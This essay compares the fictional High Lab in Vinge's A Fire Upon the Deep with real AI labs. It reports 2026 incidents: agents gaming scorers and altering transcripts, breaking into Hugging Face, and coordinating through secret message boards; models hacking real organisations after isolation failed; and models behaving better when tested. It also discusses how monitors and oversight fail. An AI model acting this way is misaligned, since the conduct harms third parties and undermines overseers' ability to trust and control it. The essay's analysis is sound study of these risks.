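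Only one small group at the High Lab had the archive, and no rival was pressing them, yet they ran it. They never had to decide whether to run an alien AI, because the Blight came out of routine improvements to their network. Trusting people to refuse assumes that they will recognise when refusing matters. An explicit request to start an AI would at least present them with that choice, so the recipes in the novel are a harder case than most in this debate.

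The rules for SETI researchers mostly concern the separate problem of how to announce a discovery. According to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025), the International Academy of Astronautics adopted its first declaration on the subject in 1989 and a shorter one in 2010. The 1989 declaration called for a confirmed detection to be made public "promptly, openly, and widely". Under the 2010 declaration, discoverers should report a detection fully and openly to the public, along with any information they have found in the signal. Turchin would add rules requiring finders to keep a message's source and contents secret and forbidding anyone to follow its instructions or run its programs. He would also jam a dangerous signal by satellite and, ideally, postpone the search until humanity has its own strong AI. His second version also proposed capital punishment and nuclear attacks on telescopes,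 but he later dropped both ideas. Barnett thinks a ban on listening is unrealistic and suggests that a committee review any message before publication.

In 2022 the Academy set up a group to revise its declaration. *Beyond the Beacon* (2026) describes the updated version, which still moves from verification to open and responsible communication. The paper adds that if a signal contained a lot of information, most of the work would shift from confirming the discovery to looking after its contents, which a short declaration can't cover in depth.

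The High Lab would have met Turchin's demand for secrecy, but it broke his rule against following the instructions. Its secrecy also kept away outside experts who might have recognised the recipe.

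## Who compares AI laboratories to High Lab, and why

Turchin, whose subject was radio telescopes, gave the novel one sentence. People who worry about AI companies ought to find the High Lab much more interesting than he did, since its staff build machines that become smarter than they are. Some of these people have compared it with real laboratories, but fewer than one might expect, and mostly in a few lines.

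### The comparison in 2026

The clearest version of the comparison comes from an essay that a reader published online in 2026, after rereading all three Zones of Thought novels. The essayist, who wrote mostly about things other than the Blight, thought that Vinge kept describing something like large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, before they existed. The main example is Focus, from *A Deepness in the Sky*, a managed brain infection that rids people of all distraction and most of what makes them human. The Focused translate, program and analyse data. They also share some failings with language models, such as hallucination (making things up) and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it).

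The essayist takes another example from *The Children of the Sky*. The children who escaped from the High Lab grew up close to the Transcend with automation that did much of their thinking. On the Tines' planet, now deep in the Slow Zone, they have only the computers of the Out of Band II, which the essayist puts at about the level of 2022. They think writing an algorithm by hand is for little kids and idiots, and when someone they know has a disease, they can't see why developing a cure should be hard. They eventually rebel, mostly because they want their thinking tools back, whatever the risk. The essayist, who uses AI at work and can feel some abilities slipping away, admits that anyone who had grown up like these children would probably want the same thing.

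The essayist discusses the High Lab only in the last two paragraphs. The Blight "didn't happen by accident", the essayist writes, because people found it in an abandoned archive, thought it looked safe and started it up again. They believed they could isolate it, learn from it and shut it off if it proved dangerous, and they were wrong. In the novel, other superintelligences help stop the Blight. The essayist sees little reason to expect such luck if people create something like it in the real world.

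The essayist's version differs from the prologue, where the researchers found an archive without knowing that the Blight was in it, and so had no plan for isolating it or turning it off. They stayed off the Net mainly to guard their find, and the nearest thing to an off switch is Pham's guess that they could have stopped early. The essayist's changes all bring the story closer to a modern AI company, which knows that it is building a powerful AI and has some plan for containing it. The changes make the comparison easier to follow but omit that nobody at the High Lab knew they were making that kind of decision.

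The remark about luck is better founded, because Countermeasure was in the same archive and a real laboratory would have nothing like it. But the essayist goes too far in crediting the rescue to superintelligences that care about the people of the Beyond. Old One did spend its last moments helping Pham and Ravna, but Countermeasure finished its work "without ever a conscious thought", and using it killed trillions.

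One person who discussed the essay remembered Vinge's AIs as more agentic than language models, meaning that they act on their own goals. Someone replied that people now build agents out of language models, and that the resemblance is mostly in the Slow Zone anyway, since Vinge shows so little of what the Powers do. They were discussing how the machines think, and neither mentioned the people who built them.

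Another reader posted five short excerpts from the prologue to a forum where AI risk is a regular topic, with a link to the annotated text and almost no comment. The choice of excerpts is the only clue to what the reader meant. The first three are about the humans, who play with fire, hardly notice that their network has transcended, and see lies on every camera. The other two are from the ghosts, copies of staff members hiding on the network, who decide to do what they can while they exist. The excerpts leave out the money, the year of building and the precautions. Presumably the reader expected others on the forum to recognise themselves in the ghosts, who know what is happening but can do very little to stop it.

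Eliezer Yudkowsky, Gwern, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo have written at length about how AI development could go wrong, but none of them seems to have made much use of the High Lab. Among people who work on AI risk, the comparison is much less popular than the novel.

### What AI-risk readers remember instead

AISafety.info's *Books about AI safety*, a reading list on an introductory site, says the novel "greatly influenced the pioneers of AI Safety". Its compilers think the most influential part was Vinge's portrayal of superintelligences that humans can't outwit. They write that this portrayal and his essays convinced some readers to start working on AI safety, which led to the birth of the field.

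They don't mention the laboratory. They summarize the plot as a conflict between two superintelligences that fight through biological proxies, leaving out how one of them got loose. For a story about why people might build a dangerous AI, they recommend *The Number* (2022), a novel told from the perspective of an AI whose only goal is to make a number go up. They say it illustrates how competitive pressure can lead to a deceptive AI. That is closer to a common worry about real companies than anything in the prologue, since the High Lab had no competitors.

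The claim about the birth of the field is hard to check, because the compilers don't name the readers Vinge convinced. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people in the field, apparently came to the singularity through *True Names*. One commenter has wondered whether he would have thought of "Friendly AI", his early term for a superintelligence designed to be good for humanity, several years sooner if he had started with *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The commenter is speculating, but assumes that a different book got him started.

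Other readers in these circles mostly remember the Blight itself. One values the novel as an early attempt to imagine an incomprehensible superintelligence and says the Blight is still creepy decades later. Another says the Blight ignores the incentives that affect other Powers and seems to value doing horrifying things to thinking beings, even when this makes it much less efficient. This reader isn't sure what the moral of the story is but tentatively offers two. One is to be thankful if a superintelligence merely wants your atoms, a joke about the standard worry that an AI might kill people to use the matter they are made of. The other is that humans aren't the upper limit of intelligence and never had any control over the superintelligence.

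People who quote the prologue may have no interest in the laboratory. In an online debate about whether a machine needs self-awareness to be dangerous, a commenter cited Vinge's remark that self-awareness is much overrated and that most automation works better without it. The line comes from the passage about the High Lab's network, but the commenter used it to make a point about minds in general.

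Vinge's readers sometimes compare laboratory incidents to his other fiction instead. In 2026, a commenter on the forum LessWrong called random developer compared the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to Vinge's story "The Cookie Monster". In the story, simulated people who lose their memories after every run find a way to leave notes for their next copies. In the hack, rogue AI agents left information for other copies of themselves on secret message boards.

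The commenter argued from natural selection, which needs variation, inheritance, limited resources, and differences in how well the variants reproduce. Language models normally change only when a company trains a new version, so selection among them is slow. If copies can pass useful notes to one another, selection could act on the notes instead, which would be much faster. The commenter expects this selection to wear away any safety training, much as a body's defences against cancer eventually fail if the person lives long enough.

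"The Cookie Monster" suits this argument better than the High Lab does. In the prologue of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the copies that hide on a network and talk in secret are the ghosts of Sjana and Arne, and they are on the humans' side.

### How science-fiction readers describe the opening

In Reactor's *The Net of a Million Lies* (2009), the novelist Jo Walton sums up the accident as "Humans poking around wake it up", but she draws no lesson about research from it. She praises Vinge's invented universe, especially its Net, because she had read the novel at least twice before she first went online in 1994 and immediately recognised Usenet from it.

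Walton's *All right, one quest. But never another!* (Reactor, 2011) mentions "a lab full of human scientists", but only as the first thing the Blight threatens before the galaxy. She reads the book as a fight between good and evil that begins with a mummy's tomb and ends in a transcendent victory. A commenter, Petar Belic, called the victory pyrrhic because the Blight might be back in a few hundred years, Pham had died, and Ravna was now the only adult among dogs and children. He also mentioned the loss of automation and networks, but not the trillions of people who died with them.

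Alan Brown, a retired reserve officer who reviews older science fiction about soldiers and explorers, describes the novel in *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* as a war story told by refugees and as an epic fantasy quest "with energy weapons instead of swords". He mentions that the expedition was looking for information that would make its whole culture wealthy, and says it "uncovers" an ancient evil instead.

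The critic John Clute reviewed the novel in 1992 and reread it in July 2019 to write an introduction for a new edition. As Clute (2020) remembers it, readers in 1992 already suspected no good would come of "hubristic tampering with a labyrinth that may contain a bad god". He thinks the scene felt exhilarating then but produced a kind of resigned dread by 2020. He was thinking about what people are doing to the Earth, not about AI, and he concludes that "we are the Perversion", a species programmed to devour itself.

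Noah Smith, who writes mainly about economics, published *Go read some Vernor Vinge* on his blog Noahpinion the day after Vinge's death in March 2024. He calls the Blight a "fascism virus" and authoritarianism in its elemental form, and groups it with the meddling administrators who are often the villains in Vinge's earlier, more libertarian fiction. Dan Nexon, who was teaching a class on science fiction and politics, had made a similar point in a comment on Walton's 2011 piece. He saw the Blight as one of three collectivist villains in Vinge's first two Zones novels, and thought Vinge had deliberately mirrored it in a smaller threat among the Tines. In political readings like these, what the Blight does to a population matters much more than how it got out.

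The comparison between High Lab and AI companies depends on the year of construction before the disaster, when the staff were building better machines and everything worked. Walton, Brown and Clute all describe the Blight as something already there, which the humans wake or uncover. Clute writes that the expedition is "more or less wiped out instantly", which skips that year. Vinge encourages this reading, since one of the ghosts calls the Blight an old evil that the humans have wakened. But the lesson of a story about waking a monster is to leave ancient dangers alone, which has little to do with AI companies.

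In EBSCO's reference entry on the novel, Straumli Realm "accidentally unleashes" the Blight, while the 2026 essayist insists it was no accident. They probably mean different things by "accident". The researchers didn't intend to release anything, which makes it an accident in the ordinary sense, but they chose every step that led to it. Investigators of industrial accidents face the same ambiguity. It makes sense that someone worried about AI companies would stress the choices.

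The parallels readers find also seem to depend on what worries them at the time. Walton saw Usenet in the novel in 1994, Clute saw a despoiled planet in 2019, and the essayist saw language models in 2026. Readers still draw the older parallels, too. *It's Not Called the Net of a Million Lies for Nothing* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, recalls the novel for its proverb about an unreliable network.

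Nobody discussing Brown's review when it appeared in 2017 compared the High Lab with a real laboratory, which isn't surprising, since AI was still a subject for jokes. One reader wasn't worried about the singularity yet because Amazon's web services couldn't stay online long enough to post a comment. Others expected it to arrive after cheap fusion power or flying cars. Somebody replied that few people had worried about atomic bombs on 5 August 1945, the day before Hiroshima.

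### Why the comparison appeals

The 2026 essayist gives two reasons fairly directly: the people in the story had grounds for thinking they were safe, and nobody in the real world is likely to come to the rescue. The rest of this account is inference from the prologue and from what the essayist and others choose to mention.

The researchers have an ordinary motive. They want to make their home rich and famous, and the plot doesn't need anyone to be mad or wicked. Real scientists can easily dismiss a story about a mad scientist because they know they aren't mad, but it is harder for them to dismiss people with a business plan, a school for their children and an occasional supply ship. The essayist doesn't mention money, which is odd, because it is the most obvious thing the High Lab has in common with an AI company.

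The precautions also sound like ones a sensible team might take. The essayist describes them as isolating the system and keeping a way to turn it off, which is closer to modern practice than to the novel and shows how easily a reader can fill in the gaps with familiar safeguards. Almost any reader who works with computers has relied on a system being offline, or on a file doing nothing until somebody opens it.

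At the High Lab, too, the benefits come long before the harm. The researchers get a network faster than anything at home, and for about a year they have no obvious reason to stop. The essayist seems to feel a similar temptation, though in connection with *The Children of the Sky*, because AI has improved the essayist's life and would be hard to give up. Most of the children in that novel were in coldsleep when their parents' laboratory fell, so they have little besides other people's word for how dangerous it was, and they want the machines back.

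Nobody notices when control is lost. The reader who posted the excerpts evidently thought this mattered, since one of the five is the sentence about the network transcending. This detail appeals to people who suspect that an AI will become dangerous without clear warning, and it gives them an image for a rather abstract idea. The argument is also convenient for those who make it, because a laboratory can't disprove it by reporting that nothing unusual has happened.

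The mistake harms people outside the lab. The essayist writes that a large slice of the galaxy died as a result, which is true if one counts the people Countermeasure killed. Brown also mentions the aliens who set out to destroy human worlds in response. Their victims at Sjandra Kei had no say in what the High Lab did and probably didn't know it existed. Anyone who thinks a few companies are gambling with everybody's lives will find the same complaint here.

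Vinge's reputation probably helps as well. Smith says that Vinge's 1983 and 1993 essays on the singularity contain basically all the concepts that AI engineers and their critics still argue about. Comparing a laboratory to High Lab therefore hints that the man who popularised the singularity foresaw the present situation. His working notes don't support this, but few readers will have looked at them.

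The prologue is also short and makes sense without the rest of the novel, so someone can post a few lines from it and expect others to understand. That would be difficult with the fall of Relay or the war on the Tines' planet.

### Was it careless capabilities research?

"Careless capabilities research" is not a very good summary of the High Lab, because Vinge writes in the prologue that the researchers would pick and choose "and be careful not to be burned". The next sentence is about humans starting fires and playing with the flames. The reader who posted excerpts began with that second sentence, so the researchers look more reckless there than they do in the book. matt.sh quotes both sentences.

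The researchers thought about safety and took precautions. Once they knew something was wrong, some of them behaved well, and they got the children out carefully.

Vinge still faults the researchers, since much of their caution amounts to reassuring themselves. The long-time reader at matt.sh remarks that when the dust around you can assemble itself into a superintelligence, you should check how far you let your programs run unattended. That is good advice, but it probably wouldn't have saved the High Lab. People were there all year, and by the end the Blight controlled what their screens showed, so they would have learned very little from more of the same monitoring.

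"Capabilities research" fits somewhat better, since the staff did some and did no safety research alongside it. But they would have called themselves archaeologists. They built faster machines to read more of the archive, much as an astronomer might buy a better computer to process more data. The ego-level programs, with their copies of two staff members, are the only clear case of the staff setting out to run a mind. Otherwise, a more capable AI was a by-product of trying to read the archive.

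The wording matters because a reader who thinks the researchers were careless will conclude that the remedy is to be careful, and staff at any AI company can reply that they already are, as the High Lab's staff could have. The essayist's own phrase, that the people "thought it looked safe", is much closer to the prologue, where they had looked for about a year and almost everything they saw was reassuring.

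## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Someone who works at an AI company might accept that the High Lab's researchers were careful and still see no resemblance to their own company. Nobody there has dug up an ancient enemy, Vinge made the accident up, and a real laboratory must consider competitors, courts and outside experts. These objections became easier to judge in the summer of 2026, when two large AI developers published accounts of break-ins by their own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared in July, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared in August.

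### A hostile mind that nobody trained

The Blight arrives complete, with goals, a past and old abilities that need only hardware. Companies train a modern AI model by adjusting the numbers inside it until it does well at the tasks they set. Such a model has no lost empire to win back, and few writers on AI risk expect it to hate anyone. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reviewed the debate for policymakers and concluded that nearly all careful accounts of superintelligence reject the idea of a malevolent machine. In these accounts the danger is indifference, because a system can do great harm while pursuing a goal that takes no account of people. Eden complains that critics attack film plots such as *The Terminator* and think they have refuted the serious argument.

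Eden's criticism of the films applies less to this novel, because Eden objects mainly to hostility that appears from nowhere, and somebody designed the Blight to be hostile. That hostility also matters much more after the flowering than before it, and the High Lab's mistakes don't depend on it. If the recipes had described a machine whose only goal was to read the archive as fast as possible, the researchers would still have taken each early success as a sign of safety, and they would still have ended up watching screens of output from machines they couldn't follow.

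The best-documented real case suggests that deception doesn't need malice. In July 2026, AI agents (models that work through long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' records on OpenAI's premises. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would read their records, and they did extensive research on altering them. The investigators found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents had no grudge against anyone and were mostly after a passing score.

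Early press coverage went too far in the other direction. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira's remark still looks right, but OpenAI later published reasoning in which an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal.

The objection is strongest on the origin of the bad behaviour. OpenAI traced it to four patterns: cheating for reward, persisting with hopeless tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, and the training reinforced it. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training that had taught agents to work in teams. Staff found most of this only afterwards,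 but they could look for it and are now rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken, whereas the High Lab's researchers could not retrain the Blight.

### Whether a story can be evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, made a more general objection in a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence. He argued that people who mentioned *The Terminator* when he talked about AI reasoned from the film as though it were a historical case, even though they didn't take it for a prophecy. Unlike a forecaster, who can admit to not knowing what will happen, a storyteller has to choose one detailed course of events, and chooses it because it makes a good story.

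Vinge put children in the High Lab because he needed them later in the plot, and he added the accident when his war draft wasn't working. He made these choices for the story, so the novel can't show how often laboratories lose control of what they build, and it shouldn't raise a reader's estimate. It can at most suggest what to look for in real laboratories, whose records have to supply the evidence.

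Some critics also think the worry came from fiction. One argued in an online discussion that much writing about AI doom rests on fan fiction, because many of the people involved arrived through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. A participant who worries about AI replied that they had deliberately avoided reading it, for that reason. The critic gave no figures and conceded that the claim might need weakening. Even if it were true of most people in the field, it would only be a reason to check their arguments carefully, since an argument can be sound whatever first got someone interested in it.

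But stories can distort how people interpret events. In November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated on television an unnamed contact's belief that superintelligence could be responsible, while saying he was 98 per cent certain the failures weren't cyberattacks. The organisations attributed the failures to ordinary faults, including a router installation and a software bug.

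Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he contrasted "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI with what he called the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has tested these allegations.

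Bonta has a point that stories about a monster waking up draw attention away from the people who chose to run the experiment. His criticism applies much less to the year of building at the High Lab, where every step towards the disaster was a human decision. The researchers differ from OpenAI, as California describes it, mainly in what they knew. They thought their machines were harmless, while OpenAI had published warnings about AI-powered hacking for years.

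### Rivals, regulators and outside evaluators

The High Lab worked alone and in secret. Real companies have rivals, which can make them safer or less safe. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review its old test records, which led it to discover its own incidents. But competition also gives companies a reason to hurry, which the High Lab didn't have.

Outside evaluators are a clearer difference. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed part of a February risk report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research was very low. In the original version of its review, METR concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this, though that doesn't mean METR thought the risk was high. No outsider ever asked the High Lab's researchers to justify their confidence.

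The evaluators still depend on the companies for access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They also wrote that, while drafting, they had kept in mind that a serious incident report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their conclusions and were unusually frank to mention this concern, but it shows how delicate the arrangement is.

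According to The Decoder, METR has since called for further investigations in which independent researchers would establish which safeguards were active, whether misbehaviour goes back to particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. OpenAI has announced a pilot programme that will give METR and three other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that one of them, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI may withhold some material.

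Legal action has mostly come late. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks, and reports that US legislators are still debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. A lawsuit can change how a company runs its next test, which helps if the previous test did limited damage.

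### Eight weeks of warning signs

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions Vinge's novel in its account, so the parallels here are an interpretation. One obvious parallel is with the prologue's sentence about the network transcending almost without the humans realising. OpenAI's timeline shows how much people there had realised, and when.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
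|---|---|---|
| May | During training, agents that should have been isolated started leaving one another notes and reached the internet. | An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out a software service that the tests relied on. | The security team repaired the service, unaware of what the notes meant, and hacking tests resumed. |
| 8–10 July | Agents set up a new message board. More than 50 joined within hours. | OpenAI had monitors that check agents' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. |
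| 11–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. | OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. |
| 13–19 July | Agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. | Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI began stopping the tests. | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack on 20 July. It went public the next day. |

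About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

Like the High Lab's, OpenAI's loss of control happened during routine work, and nobody had to make a dramatic decision. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. But the High Lab's researchers could have noticed very little, because the Blight controlled their screens. At OpenAI the evidence was in plain text, and some staff had seen part of it. The information didn't reach the people who needed it, as happens in many industrial accidents that involve no superintelligence.

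About 1,200 agents used the message board, but they also behaved less like the Blight than one might expect from that number alone. One agent handed out work to hundreds of others, and together they got further than any of them could have alone. But they also got in one another's way, argued about tactics and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to join in. One agent stopped because the attack was unauthorised, then carried on when another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The High Lab's researchers made a similar mistake when they took the archive's advice about supply ships, since they had no reason to obey the archive either.

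The investigators disagree somewhat about what the agents were after. OpenAI says looking up solutions online was a primary driver, while Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mostly meant to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Either way, the attack was pointless, because the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had found an answer, but OpenAI's version didn't, and most of them already had an answer that would have passed.

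### Isolation that nobody had checked

Anthropic's incidents are a closer match for the High Lab's belief that staying offline made it safe. In hacking exercises, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, left the machines connected. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, one of them in four of the runs.

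Anthropic describes three different reactions from three models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Its reasoning eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was 2026.
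- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

At the High Lab, the people misunderstood their situation while the machine understood it. Anthropic's case was partly the reverse, in that the models misunderstood their situation because their makers had told them something false that the makers also believed. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That seems fair for the research model but less fair for Opus 4.7, which carried on after the false belief was no longer tenable.

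The High Lab's isolation also failed differently from Anthropic's. The lab really was off the Net, but this protected it only from thieves. Anthropic had chosen the right precaution but hadn't checked that it was in place. That mistake is much easier to fix, and Anthropic lists several measures that might have caught it, such as testing every connection before the exercises began and watching the records in real time.

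### Behaving well because someone is watching

Bostrom's treacherous turn depends on an AI that behaves better when it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that over an experimental training run, the rate at which models' written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. They also found evidence that models were less likely to misbehave covertly when they recognised a test, so a good result partly reflects the testing itself.

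This weakens the main source of reassurance, much as the High Lab's researchers learned less than they thought from the friendly archive and the well-behaved early machines. The behavior arose during ordinary training, without anybody trying to produce it. This doesn't show that any model was biding its time, since a student who behaves better when a teacher is in the room isn't necessarily plotting anything.

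The researchers could measure the change only because the models wrote it down. The High Lab had no comparable record of the Blight's reasoning. OpenAI found such records very effective for spotting the July activity afterwards, but this advantage could shrink. Some of the agents in July were already working on ways to alter their own transcripts, and a model could also recognise a test without writing about it.

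### Depending on machine-made parts

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. The High Lab's staff were in a similar position once their own computers became front ends for machines built from the recipes.

The percentage measures who typed the code, though, and is weak evidence of who understands it. Anthropic's engineers can read the code, test it and throw it away, whereas the High Lab's staff could no longer follow theirs. The figure also comes from Anthropic itself, and it doesn't show how carefully people review what Claude writes, which matters most for the comparison.

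Checking has started to depend on machines too. Wijk and colleagues had so many long transcripts that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, which would take one person over 900 years to read at one a minute, day and night. The scan found a fourth incident, from January, that nobody had discovered until August.

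This is less alarming than the High Lab's position, because a person can always read a transcript. But a person can read only the transcripts that somebody or something has selected. If the checking model tends to overlook the same things as the model it checks, a sample of its findings won't reveal the problem. Even the Blight had blind spots at the High Lab that it found only when it looked for them.

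### What the laboratories could still do

The strongest evidence against the comparison is that Anthropic and OpenAI had time to respond. Within seconds of the flowering, the High Lab had lost its chance to correct anything. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day it found suspicious transcripts, identified three incidents the next day, and contacted the victims three days later. Two victims had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. OpenAI quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the model mainly responsible, paused one kind of training for the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, accepting what it called significant cost and delay.

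The damage was also limited. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently linked to hacking tests, and reported no effect on other customer-facing models or datasets. The agents also obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. Anthropic found no sign that a model had copied itself out of a test, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a model that kept running after its operators shut it down.

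The small scale of the harm in July doesn't mean later incidents will be as small. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that a swarm like the one in July might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He was arguing for slower development and didn't give a probability. The agents in July could already run large projects together, and some set their own tasks aside to collect access and credentials for the group. Even if Amodei's timing is off, a more capable group that behaved the same way could do much more harm.

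The companies' openness is reassuring only to the extent that it is complete. Reuters reports that AI firms have often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a count of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 by Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against such incidents. The median delay before disclosure was 70 days, and companies fully explained the root cause in less than a quarter of the cases. The count leaves out unreported incidents, so the true record is probably worse.

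California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public when the state sued. IBTimes UK points out that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI learned of the loss of control in July. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, but OpenAI wrote in its published account that its own monitoring had alerted it. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem. He said the lawsuit singled it out over something every major laboratory had identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

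Under safeguards OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive its most serious alerts should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. California alleges that on 20 September an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone stepped in. If that alert was among the most serious, the response took about four times as long as OpenAI's rule allows.
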